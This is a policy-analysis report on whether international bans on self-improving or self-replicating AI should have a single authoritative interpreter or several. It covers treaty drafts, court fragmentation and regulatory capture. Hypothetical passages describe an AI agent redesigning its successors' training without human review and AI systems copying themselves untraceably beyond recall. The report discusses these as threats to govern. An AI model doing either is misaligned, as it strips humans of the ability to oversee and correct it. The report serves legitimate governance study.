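# Whether interpretive pluralism helps or harms safety-critical AI prohibitions

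## What it means for one AI prohibition to have several interpreters

Scientists, campaigners and some governments want to ban outright certain uses and behaviours of artificial intelligence that they consider unacceptable in all circumstances, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. These bans are usually called red lines. Because a ban of one or two sentences settles little by itself, somebody has to decide what the words mean and whether a particular system falls under them. A legal system can give that task to one body or to several that may disagree.

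A final interpreter is a body whose reading of a rule binds every other body that applies it. Under interpretive pluralism, no reading is binding in this way, so regulators, courts or treaty bodies may each interpret the rule with authority. The choice between these arrangements is part of an older debate in international law between constitutionalists, who want legal orders to share one framework with settled ranks and principles, and legal pluralists, who hold that legal orders do and should interact without a common superior. Much of that debate has concerned matters such as trade and human rights, where a later decision can often repair a bad one. It is less clear which side is right about safety-critical prohibitions, meaning those whose breach could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.

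This report uses the definition of interpretive pluralism in *Securing the Rule of Law through Interpretive Pluralism* (2007), by the American law professor Richard Stith: "nothing more than the absence of a single binding or authoritative interpretation". Stith was writing about constitutions and argued that no single court should control the meaning of a whole legal system, but one can use his definition without accepting that argument. In France, his own example, the Constitutional Council judges whether statutes fit the constitution and the Council of State judges whether regulations do, so the same text has two official interpreters. By contrast, Ukraine's constitution at the time made the Constitutional Court's interpretations final and binding throughout the country. A court that settles a dispute between two parties becomes a final interpreter only if everyone else must adopt its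 reading in later cases too.

Stith's pluralism concerns authority, meaning who may bind whom. He thought one could still judge a reading by how well it fits the text, and he did not hold that all readings are equally valid. Two regulators can both be entitled to interpret a ban even if one of them interprets it badly.

### The Global Call and the ban on self-improvement

The most prominent attempt to turn red lines into an international agreement is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award. They urge governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign offers examples but endorses no particular list, leaving the definitions to scientists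 and diplomats.

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Two days earlier, talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, one of the Call's examples, had ended without a commitment to binding rules. States will work on a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner. The organisers' timetable was more modest than their headline demand. Its goal for the end of 2026 was either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement in which willing states would open them. A small coalition could still issue such a statement in December,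 though that would only start the negotiations.

One of the Call's examples would forbid anyone to build or release systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers trace it to Chinese and American scientists. A closely related earlier version is the first red line in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading AI scientists. That version rules out any AI that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and extends the ban to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The Call's version adds the word "significantly" and omits both the requirement of assistance and the sentence about new systems. Perhaps nobody meant much by these differences, but an interpreter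 would still have to give them some meaning.

Suppose a treaty forbids AI systems to replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. An AI company uses an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, to write much of the training code for the company's next model. In January the research director signed a document allowing the agent to make any change it finds useful, within a fixed computing budget. Has the company broken the ban?

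One dispute is over whether the word "itself" covers successor models. A regulator might reason that the next model is a different system, with different internal parameters, so an agent that builds it has improved something else and will be no more capable tomorrow. A second regulator might answer that the ban exists to keep people in charge while AI abilities grow from one generation to the next, and that a ban that left out successors would miss most of that growth. The second regulator can point to the scientists' statement, which expressly covers new systems. The first can reply that the treaty's negotiators had that sentence in front of them and did not use it. Lawyers routinely argue from both purpose and omission, and both regulators may be acting in good faith.

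The other dispute is about what "explicit" means. On one reading it means "not implied", so a signed document is fully explicit. On another, people explicitly authorise a change only if they know what it is, and in January the director could not know what the agent would write in May. The scientists' phrase "and assistance" would have largely settled this, since nobody can assist with a change they have never seen. A possible compromise is to accept a standing approval if it names the permitted kinds of change and lapses after a few months.

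Both disputes concern what the words mean. Two bodies could agree on the meaning and still differ about the facts, such as how much of the code the agent wrote, or how much of the new model's gain came from that code and how much from extra data or computing power. Evaluators with different access to the company could honestly reach different figures.

Interpreters could also agree on the meaning of a prohibition and on the facts, but disagree about whether its words cover those facts. Suppose everyone accepts that successors count, that "significantly" requires a substantial contribution to the gain, and that the agent's code accounts for about a fifth of it. Whether a fifth is substantial is a matter of judgement that further measurement will not settle. In practice, meaning, fact and application overlap, because an evaluator who picks a test for "significant improvement" has already chosen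 a meaning. Distinguishing them is still useful, since better evidence can settle a disagreement about facts but not one about meaning, and a mistake about meaning will recur in every later case.

Some supporters of red lines expect this ban to be among the easier ones to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that it is easier to define technically than a ban on "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That seems right for copying but too optimistic for improving. For any vague red line, the post proposes marking out what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area until little doubt remains. It assigns this work to policymakers, regulators and experts but does not specify whose boundary prevails if they disagree.

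### Wrongful permissions and wrongful bans

An interpreter can err by allowing something the drafters of the prohibition meant to stop (a wrongful permission) or by stopping something they did not mean to stop (a wrongful ban). Suppose a regulator accepts the January document as explicit authorisation, and the agent then redesigns the training method over the next three generations of models while nobody reads its changes. That would be a wrongful permission, because preventing such unreviewed redesign is the ban's central purpose. A court would issue a wrongful ban if it held that any line of AI-written training code brings a model under the prohibition, and therefore halted a company whose engineers had used a coding assistant to repair a data-loading script and had checked every line.

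The standard in both definitions is the purpose of the prohibition, not the opinion of other interpreters, so five bodies may agree and all be mistaken. Stith's caveat matters here because if all readings were equally valid, no ruling could be wrongful. Purposes are themselves open to argument, and reasonable people would differ about what the drafters wanted in many cases between the unread redesign and the repaired script.

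A wrongful ban is also likely to come to light sooner than a wrongful permission, because the company under the ban has good reason to complain, appeal and publish its case. A wrongful permission benefits the company that receives it, so there may be no complaint until something has gone wrong.

### Catastrophic harm and irreversible harm

How much a wrongful permission matters depends on its consequences. Writers on red lines often pair "catastrophic", which describes the size of a harm, with "irreversible", which describes whether it can be undone, and the law has not settled on either. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, attaches duties to "catastrophic risk". Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that this category has no direct counterpart in the European Union's AI Act. They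 adopt the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which mentions irreversibility only for disruption of critical infrastructure.

The severity of a harm does not determine whether an authority can still correct the mistake behind it. An AI-assisted cyberattack could black out a large region for two weeks, killing many people and causing billions in losses. Engineers could still restore the grid, and the authority that misjudged the attacking system could change its ruling before the next case. By contrast, a system that copies itself onto computers nobody can trace could have hurt no one on the first day, but no regulator could call the copies back, so a corrected ruling would come too late to stop them.

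The deaths in the blackout are also irreversible, as is nearly every serious harm in the strict sense. A narrower sense is more useful for judging how institutions should read a ban. In this sense, a harm is irreversible when no later decision can restore what the ban protected, including people's ability to control the system. The size of a harm then determines how much damage a wrongful permission does, and its reversibility determines whether another interpreter can still correct the mistake. The guest post on the OECD's site argues that fines and criminal penalties may address some harms but cannot deter behaviour that ends in irreversible loss of human control. A wrongful ban is usually easier to undo than a wrongful permission because an authority can lift it, although a long delay to something valuable may do permanent damage.

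Self-replication that produces untraceable copies is irreversible immediately, but it might become catastrophic later, or never. An authority that waits for catastrophic harm before acting will act too late to help.

### Who would read the ban today

The fullest evidence on existing interpreters comes from a mapping by Schwab and colleagues, published as a working paper in August 2026. It covers the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Schwab and colleagues call these jurisdictions AI middle powers, meaning that they host no frontier AI developer but carry weight as markets or rule-makers. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' publications, using the same search terms everywhere, and tested each instrument's relevance to general-purpose AI in eight steps.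 They coded 101 instruments provision by provision, recorded the absence of a rule as a finding, and had outside experts check the results for every jurisdiction.

The study leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, as well as defence instruments and court rulings. It also covers only what the texts require, not what officials do with them.

National regulators would be the most numerous interpreters of a self-improvement ban, but few of them were set up to regulate AI. Of the 144 public bodies in the mapping, 53 are ministries or departments, 33 regulate a particular sector such as finance, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Slightly under half of the 144 have enforcement powers. Of the 31 bodies that governments created specifically for AI, only four have such powers, and one of those, a Kenyan commissioner's office, has only been proposed in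 a bill.

Courts would interpret the ban where a state wrote it into criminal law or a company challenged a regulator's order. They tend to rule only after the conduct, and often after the harm.

No treaty body can currently rule on the ban. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, and it addresses neither loss of control nor AI help with weapons of mass destruction. The organisers of the Global Call concede that "there is no single global authority for AI". They propose a treaty that national governments would translate into domestic law. An international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance. This plan would give the ban several interpreters unless the treaty named one whose reading bound the rest.

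Technical evaluators would supply most of the facts. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it has no statutory mandate and sees only the models that companies choose to submit. The independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research test models before release under voluntary arrangements, and evaluators report that they get days rather than weeks for the work. METR also advises the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risk. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an evaluation body of some kind, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

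Developers would be the first to interpret the ban, when they decide what to let an agent do. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in existing rules, and 90 of these allow or require self-assessment. Leading companies have written their own thresholds into published safety frameworks, and in September 2026 technology firms signed a "morally binding" accord to police their own development, as Euronews reported in *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). A developer's interpretation binds nobody else, but it may be the only one that exists for a system no outsider has examined.

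### Bans on uses and bans on capabilities

Which of these bodies matters most depends on what a prohibition targets. Schwab and colleagues distinguish capability prohibitions, which concern what a system can do regardless of how it is used, from use prohibitions, which concern an application, and outcome prohibitions, which concern a harmful result. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 concern uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes. They argue that the international debate is largely about capabilities, and about requiring developers to show before release that a model lacks a given dangerous ability. The contrast between the debate and the prohibitions they found is somewhat weaker than it sounds, since the Call's own list contains six examples of forbidden uses and four of forbidden behaviours, but it holds for self-improvement.

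Evaluators can test for a capability before release, whereas regulators, police and courts can usually enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has misused the system. What a ban covers also depends heavily on its wording. The Call's version forbids systems "capable of" improving themselves without authorisation. Read literally, it would prohibit a system that had this capability but had never used it, and the research director's January document would be irrelevant.

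Interpreters have had little practice reading such a rule in domestic law. About half of the use prohibitions in the mapping are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, and no prohibition of any kind specifies a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Breaches of absolute bans, the form closest to a red line, are also the most likely to go unnoticed, because 27 of the 39 bans specify no means of detecting them.

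Jurisdictions address the same danger in very different terms. Schwab and colleagues found four formulations for loss of control. Ethics instruments in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for real-time kill switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions that a system takes autonomously. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which binds only its signatories, sets out a process under which a developer must not proceed.

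The Emirati wording probably does not cover the company's agent. The New South Wales wording covers copying more clearly than improvement. In India, the outcome would depend on whether writing training code is a critical action and whether the January document amounts to approval. In Europe, the analysis would presumably start from the developer's own assessment of risk. These are four separate rules rather than four readings of one rule. But if states signed a single ban now, the officials who work with these texts would be among its first interpreters, and they would probably read it with their own rules in mind.

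## The case for a single final interpreter

Constitutionalists in international law start by objecting that nobody designed the present order. States created treaties, courts and agencies one at a time, often after a war or a trade bargain, and powerful states had the most say. A constitution lets a people step back from such an inheritance, keep the parts they can justify and settle who may do what. Krisch, in *The case for pluralism in postnational law*, describes the attraction as taking common affairs back from chance, history and power. He thinks world society is too divided for the project, but he does not deny its attraction.

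A shared framework also matters to anyone who has to obey the rules, because it helps courts decide like cases alike and lets people know in advance what the rules prohibit. Suppose one court holds that a ban on self-improving AI covers successor models and another holds that it does not. Two companies that did the same thing could then face opposite rulings, and neither could have known beforehand which court would hear its case.

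Constitutionalists differ over where the framework would come from. Bardo Fassbender finds it in the UN Charter, which he reads as the international community's constitution, ranking above states and specialised treaties. Erika de Wet finds it in shared values, and for her the highest law consists of rules that no state may contract out of and duties that each state owes to all the others, with human rights at the core. Anne Peters calls her version compensatory. In her view, globalisation has put many decisions beyond the reach of national constitutions, so international law has to supply some of the limits they no longer can. The political theorist David Held wanted to allocate powers on principle, giving everyone affected by an issue a say in it and making decisions at the lowest level able to handle them. He expected plenty of argument about which level that was but, as Krisch reports,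 thought it better to resolve the argument in public under one overarching principle than to leave it to dominant states or markets.

The constitutionalists give reasons for wanting one framework, but these do not quite amount to a demand for a final interpreter, which needs its own argument. A red line looks much like one of de Wet's highest rules, since it is supposed to hold in all circumstances, but ranking a rule above others does not settle who may interpret it. The ban on genocide ranks about as high as a rule can, yet in 2000 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, had claims pending under the Genocide Convention while separate criminal tribunals were trying individuals for the same crime. Peters does not even want a strict ranking of legal orders. Deplano (2013), in *Fragmentation and Constitutionalisation of International Law*, reports that she sees national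 and international law as a network.

### The court presidents' warnings

Judges came closer to making that argument. By the late 1990s states had set up a tribunal for the law of the sea, a dispute system for world trade, and criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The ICJ could not hear appeals from any of them. In October 1999 the ICJ's president, Stephen Schwebel, told the UN General Assembly's *39th plenary meeting* (1999) that he welcomed the new bodies. He said the serious conflict some people had feared among them had not appeared so far.

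His successor, Gilbert Guillaume, was more alarmed. In *The Proliferation of International Judicial Bodies* (2000), a speech to the Assembly's legal committee, he warned of forum shopping, in which a party picks the court most likely to rule in its favor. He thought it possible that Australia and New Zealand had taken a dispute with Japan over bluefin tuna to the Law of the Sea Tribunal mainly because its interim orders were easy to enforce. The tribunal granted the orders, and the arbitrators who later heard the case revoked them. Guillaume also worried that judges who measure their court's importance by its caseload might begin to shape their rulings to attract litigants. The equivalent for an AI ban would be a regulator that developers seek out because it approves things quickly.

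He also feared contradictory judgments, and his example was a split over when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group. The ICJ had held that the United States was not responsible for the acts of the contra rebels in Nicaragua unless it had "effective control" over them. In the 1999 case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, the Yugoslav tribunal criticised that test and required only that a foreign state have "overall control" of the group. Under an AI treaty, a similar split might lead one tribunal to hold a government responsible only for projects it had directed in detail, and another to hold it responsible for any project under its general supervision.

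But the evidence for a crisis was thin. Guillaume gave two examples of conflicting case law, and he counted some 15 ICJ judgments that referred to the decisions of other courts. In Tadić, the tribunal was deciding whether a war was international, which was not the question in Nicaragua. The presidents were hardly neutral, either. Schwebel began his speech by remarking that "where one stands depends on where one sits". The day before he warned the legal committee, Guillaume asked the full Assembly for more money and pointed out that the Yugoslav tribunal's budget was roughly ten times the ICJ's (Guillaume, 2000, *Address by H.E. Judge Gilbert Guillaume*).

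Guillaume doubted that states had the will to make the ICJ a court of appeal over other tribunals. Both presidents instead suggested that other tribunals facing an important question of general international law should ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion through the General Assembly or the Security Council. Guillaume compared this to how national courts in the European Union refer questions to the European Court of Justice. But the European court's answers bind the national court that asked, whereas ICJ advisory opinions are not binding, so the proposal would not have made the ICJ a final interpreter.

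The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, took up the problem in 2000 under the title "Risks ensuing from the fragmentation of international law". Two years later it replaced "risks" with "difficulties". *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), the report that Koskenniemi completed as chairman of the commission's study group, examines how lawyers can deal with conflicting rules. They can ask whether the special rule displaces the general one, whether the later treaty displaces the earlier one, or whether one obligation outranks the other. They can also read each treaty in the light of the rest of the law. The report concluded that "no homogeneous, hierarchical meta-system is realistically available" to remove the conflicts altogether (quoted in Deplano). According to a UN press account, a speaker who presented the work to the General Assembly's legal committee in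 2006 said that the law's unity might be in less danger than people had feared.

That conclusion was probably right for most of international law. It helps less with a red line, because the Commission's methods are mostly for choosing between two rules. Two regulators who disagree about the word "itself" are reading the same rule, so they can't use a principle about special or later treaties to decide who is right.

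### Why catastrophic harm strengthens the case

International lawyers could work for years with two tests of state control because a later judgment could always reconcile them. The safety argument for a final interpreter starts from harms that leave no time for this. Its fullest statement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Scher and colleagues want states to halt work towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They do not present their case as one about interpretation, but it can be adapted into one with few changes.

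If an uncontrollable AI system can endanger everyone no matter where it is built, each state has a stake in how every other state interprets the ban on such systems. This is not true of all proposed red lines. A government that uses AI to score its citizens' conduct mostly harms its own citizens, so a lax interpretation of a ban on this in one country leaves people elsewhere about as safe as before.

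Where harm spreads, a single lax reading is enough to expose everyone. Scher and colleagues compare their draft with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has probably kept the number of nuclear states down even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. That treaty can be worth having despite several failures, but they argue that a ban on superintelligence cannot fail even once, so ten strict regulators give no protection against an eleventh who permits the fatal project. The chance that at least one regulator errs depends on how many there are, how often each errs, and how independently they judge.

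Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a joint halt by the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. A treaty with two readings can also leave one country pausing alone, even if every country has signed it. Suppose two rival governments disagree about whether the treaty bars companies from using agents to build their next models. Companies in the stricter country stop, while those in the other carry on. The stricter government's companies then have a strong argument for adopting the looser reading. This can happen without either government cheating, although each will probably suspect the other of it.

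Verification is another reason for a single final interpreter. If the parties disagree about what "significant" improvement means, inspectors cannot tell from their measurements whether anyone has broken the ban. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties often use numbers for this reason. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left much less to argue about than a ban on "large" tests would have.

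These steps support different conclusions. The first two show only that no state should be laxer than some common minimum, since a country that is stricter endangers nobody. The arguments about restraint and verification go further, because they require the parties to share a reading and to know that they share it. A sufficiently precise text might achieve this without a powerful interpreter, but precise texts about AI go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at a fixed limit could in four years produce a model that would now require about eighty times as much computing. Somebody therefore has to keep revising the limit, and in doing so decides what the ban means.

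### Who interprets the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues has two central bodies, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body that works under it. Much of the text is designed to leave little to interpret. It prohibits any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetical steps, and requires approval for any run above 10^22. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit. The draft's definition of superintelligence is much harder to apply, because it covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

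The Technical Body proposes changes to the technical definitions. If delay would be a security risk, its director-general can change the training limits or the boundaries of forbidden research immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either Council member can veto it. A division of the Technical Body, with a representative from every party, has the express task of interpreting and clarifying which research the treaty restricts. This work would be necessary because the article on research relies on words such as "significantly" and "materially".

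The AI company whose research director signed a standing approval for its agent would have a much clearer position under this treaty. Neither the director's signature nor whether a successor model counts as "itself" would matter. If the next model needed more than 10^24 operations, the company could not train it at all. If it needed between 10^22 and 10^24, the company could use only methods on an approved list, which would exclude anything new that the agent had invented. An American and a Chinese inspector would also have to approve the run in writing, and under this any-veto rule, either interpreter's refusal would stop it. Below 10^22 operations, the agent's work could still be forbidden research, but a single body, the division, would decide whether it improved training methods "significantly".

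Disputes go to the Council. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then adjudicate, order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. For most of the world, this makes the United States and China the final interpreter when they agree. The two countries have no final interpreter for disputes with each other. All "proactive" decisions of the Council need consensus. A finding of breach is presumably one of these, in which case neither country could be found in breach without its own consent.

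The treaty also lets each party act first on its own interpretation in an emergency, when the stakes are highest, even though its drafters believe that one failure would be fatal. A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty may take "Protective Actions", up to sabotaging or bombing data centres. It should do so only as a last resort, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. A wrongful ban is no longer the easier mistake to reverse once a state has enforced it with an airstrike. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

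The draft centralises the interpretation of rules more than fact-finding. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both. Scher and colleagues value this redundancy and say they have centralised only the few functions that must be, such as maintaining and clarifying the limits. This seems to me the most defensible part of the design, since two teams of inspectors can catch each other's errors without creating a second version of the rule.

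### Capture and rigidity

A final interpreter is also the obvious target for lobbying. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw lessons from the history of other international institutions, which is still useful although their picture of AI governance is long out of date. They warn that centralisation can make capture easier by giving lobbyists a single target, and cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Capture of a final interpreter would also do wider damage, because its wrongful permissions would bind regulators who could see that they were wrong.

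Cihon and colleagues add that a system of many bodies is open to capture too, since powerful actors can afford to send people to every meeting and small ones cannot. The Scher draft is partly protected against capture because anyone who wanted to loosen its limits would have to win over both Washington and Beijing, which would be hard for a single company. That protection is much weaker if both governments are tempted to loosen the limits, for example to speed up economic growth.

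Rigidity is the more serious problem for this design. Cihon and colleagues describe central institutions that were slow to create and slow to change. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and the International Labour Organization struggled in the 1990s to reform its own procedures. Slow creation counts against any ambitious treaty, including one that leaves interpretation to the parties, but slow change bears directly on a final interpreter. As Scher and colleagues say, the need for consensus protects the limits against pressure to relax them, but it also allows either power to block a tightening. While methods improve, a fixed limit becomes more permissive every year. Their ban on research should slow that improvement, though they doubt it would stop it. Deadlock would therefore tend to produce wrongful permissions.

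Drafters could reduce this danger by letting either Council member tighten a limit while requiring both to loosen one, much as either inspector can already stop a training run. Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic renegotiation and clauses that make rules expire, and the draft provides for a review conference every three years. An expiry clause would need care in a safety-critical prohibition, because the ban would lapse if the parties failed to agree on a replacement.

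Strict central rules also tend to deter states from joining. Cihon and colleagues call this the dilemma of breadth and depth. In their example, the negotiators of the Paris climate agreement accepted few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The safety argument depends on both breadth and depth, since a state outside the treaty is as dangerous as a lax one inside it. Scher and colleagues would allow only parties to own large numbers of AI chips, and would keep sanctions and, as a last resort, force available against other states. Their single reading of the ban would apply worldwide only if the two leading powers were willing to impose it.

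### Whether constitutional language brings unity

Deplano doubts that constitutionalism can deliver what its supporters promise. She argues that they disagree about what a constitution beyond the state would be, and that most of them write about whether international institutions are legitimate, not how to resolve conflicts between rules. International law rests on the consent of states with differing interests, and calling part of it a constitution does not create a ranking of rules that those states have declined to adopt.

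A defender of a final interpreter can concede nearly all of this. States can name one body whose reading of one treaty binds its parties without adopting a world constitution. The concession even makes the proposal more plausible, because governments would give up the final say on only a few definitions, and the rest of international law would remain as disorderly as it is now.

But a dispute can fall under several treaties at once, each with its own court. Deplano describes Ireland's objection to a British nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. One tribunal considered only a convention on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic, and found that Britain had not broken its duty to share information. A second, under the law of the sea convention, suspended its proceedings to avoid a conflicting decision. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that it alone had jurisdiction over the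 dispute, since both countries were member states, and that Ireland had broken European law by taking the case to another tribunal. The ruling protected the unity of European law, but some scholars think it made international law as a whole more fragmented.

An AI council would meet the same difficulty. Trade tribunals could review its limits on chip sales, and human rights courts could review its monitoring of researchers. Its members might ask the UN Security Council to back their rulings, and on Fassbender's view of the Charter, that backing should place the rulings above any competing law. But in the 2008 Kadi case, the European Court of Justice held that member states could not carry out a Security Council resolution in a way that violated basic rights under European law. So even if a treaty made the council's reading of the ban final for every party, a European court could still refuse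 to let governments enforce that reading.

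## The case for many interpreters

Krisch counts the Kadi ruling in pluralism's favour. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was on a UN sanctions list, and in 2005 a lower EU court gave the Security Council's decision precedence, which left his rights with little protection. A later judgment went in his favour. Krisch thinks Kadi was better off because no single body had the last word, though a constitutionalist can regret the judgment as a blow to the unity of law.

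*Fragmentation of International Law* and the court presidents' speeches treated the spread of separate tribunals as a problem to manage. The American international lawyer William Burke-White disagreed in *International Legal Pluralism* (2005). He argued that international law was becoming a pluralist system, and that its rules and institutions could grow stronger as a result. He may well be right about the system, but a single rule can fail even when the system as a whole is doing well. The case for several interpreters of an AI ban therefore needs more specific reasons. Pluralists have offered several, which depend on quite different conditions.

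### Several readings of one text

Krisch defends what he calls systemic pluralism, which he distinguishes from another situation that is also often called pluralism. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick described systemic pluralism in the European Union in the 1990s. National courts traced all public power to their own constitutions, while EU institutions traced their power to the EU treaty, and no higher rule could decide between them.

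Daniel Halberstam, an American law professor, uses "interpretive pluralism" for a milder situation, in which rival institutions claim authority to interpret the same document. In the United States, for example, Congress, the president and the Supreme Court can each claim authority to interpret the Constitution. Krisch calls this institutional pluralism and considers it closer to constitutionalism than to his own view, because the shared text gives the rivals some means of settling their dispute.

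A treaty banning self-improving AI would mostly produce the kind of dispute Halberstam describes, over the wording of one shared text. A dispute would become systemic if a national constitutional court held that its own constitution outranked the treaty. Krisch's arguments therefore need some adjustment before they apply to an AI ban, but the adjustment makes the pluralist's task easier, since defending several readings of a common rule does not require defending a world without common rules.

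### Adaptation and learning

A constitution preserves some of the circumstances in which people wrote it. Krisch's example is the US Senate, where every state has equal representation. That was tolerable when the states' populations differed less, but it is now almost impossible to change. He expects the problem to be worse beyond the nation-state, where institutions and ideas of justice change faster, so he would leave the relations between legal orders open to political revision.

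AI changes faster than anything Krisch had in mind. The Council in the Scher draft might deadlock over an outdated training limit, but a national regulator with authority to reinterpret the ban could tighten or loosen it at once.

Flexibility alone does not produce learning. Krisch relies on Charles Sabel for the claim that many authorities learn better than one. *Learning from Difference* (2008), Sabel's study of the European Union with Jonathan Zeitlin, describes a method called experimentalist governance. Central and local bodies first agree on broad goals and ways of measuring progress. The local bodies then pursue the goals as they see fit. In exchange for this freedom, they must report their results and take part in peer review, which compares them with others who have tried different means to the same ends. The participants use what they find to revise the goals, measures and procedures,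 and then start again.

This method suits the dispute over "explicit" authorisation. Suppose a treaty sets the goal that people must understand and approve the changes an AI agent makes to the next model. One country requires an engineer to sign off every change. Another accepts a standing approval that names the permitted kinds of change and lapses after three months. Both plant some harmful changes as a test and report how many the reviewers catch. After a year, the peer reviewers find that engineers in the first country are approving hundreds of changes a day without reading them, while those in the second examine fewer changes and catch more of the harmful ones. The parties could then rewrite the definition. A final interpreter choosing between the two readings at the outset might easily have picked the first because it sounded stricter, even though it worked worse.

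Sabel's argument is strongest where local conditions vary, knowledge is uncertain and circumstances change quickly, all of which are true of AI. But it also depends on honest reports and on failures that people can survive and study, and after an irreversible harm there might be nothing left to revise.

Krisch himself limits the argument from adaptation. A flexible order yields to social pressure in any direction. It works well when the participants listen to argument and share what they know. When change takes a bad direction and they show less goodwill, he writes, more rigid forms may be preferable. He concludes that adaptability may be a virtue only in "potentially quite limited" conditions.

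Krisch would consider rigidity when people are strongly tempted to break a rule, which is a large concession for anyone applying his argument to red lines. People usually propose an absolute ban because they expect that kind of temptation. A company close to a major advance wants a generous reading of the ban, and so does a government that fears a rival will get there first. However, Krisch does not say that rigidity requires a single interpreter, and several bodies could apply a limit that none of them was free to relax.

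### Interest, ideology and innovation

In the United States, federal and state courts have long been able to hear the same dispute in many cases, though managing the overlap requires a good deal of complicated doctrine. Robert Cover's *The Uses of Jurisdictional Redundancy* (1981) defends this overlap on the three grounds named in its subtitle: interest, ideology and innovation.

Judges in one system may have a personal or institutional stake in the outcome, in which case a court outside that system can be fairer. A higher court in the same system is less likely to correct a mistake caused by ideology, since everyone in the system may share the belief behind it, but a court with a different history might not. The argument closest to Sabel's is about innovation. If one system's judges resist a new legal idea, another's can try it.

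An AI regulator funded by fees from the companies it approved would have an interest in approving them. Ideology could also bias a regulator. The officials in a ministry might all have learned to treat each new model as a separate product, for example. None of them would think to ask whether an agent that builds its successor is improving itself, and appealing to the minister would not help. A foreign regulator with a background in nuclear or biological safety might ask that question immediately.

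Cover's argument persuaded many American proceduralists, and one of them, Jay Tidmarsh, admits accepting it on faith. In a 2023 review for Jotwell, an online journal that discusses recent legal scholarship, Tidmarsh considered new work by Helen Hershkoff and Luke Norris on how corporations use overlapping jurisdiction to avoid accountability. Companies move cases into federal court when they expect a friendlier hearing, and use arbitration agreements to keep consumers and employees out of court. They also steer some disputes to administrative agencies, which delays enforcement and raises their opponents' costs. Hershkoff and Norris link these tactics to a drift towards oligarchy. Tidmarsh finds that link more theoretical than proven, but thinks lawyers must reassess the value of redundancy if Hershkoff and Norris are right.

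Cover's hopes and these findings are compatible, because the effect of an extra forum depends on who gets to choose it. Another court helps someone whom a biased court has turned away, but it also helps a company looking for a lenient one. If a treaty let several authorities investigate and prosecute breaches of an AI ban, a developer would have to satisfy all of them, and one captured regulator could do less damage. But if any one of several authorities could grant permission, the developer would need to find only one that was captured, careless or underfunded.

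### Contesting the powerful

Cover worried about judges and officials, while Krisch's argument from contestation is about the states and elites that write constitutions. His argument has a weak and a strong form. According to the weak form, an international constitution drafted today would mostly reflect the wishes of today's dominant states, so it would be better to wait until world politics is fairer, which supports pluralism only until then.

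The strong form, which Krisch finds in the work of the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, has no such end date. In this view, powerful groups will shape the official law of any society, and weaker groups will always need other legal orders from which to oppose it. Krisch adds some support from Ran Hirschl, who compared countries that had recently adopted constitutional rights and judicial review. Hirschl concluded that political elites had often adopted them to protect their own position against challengers.

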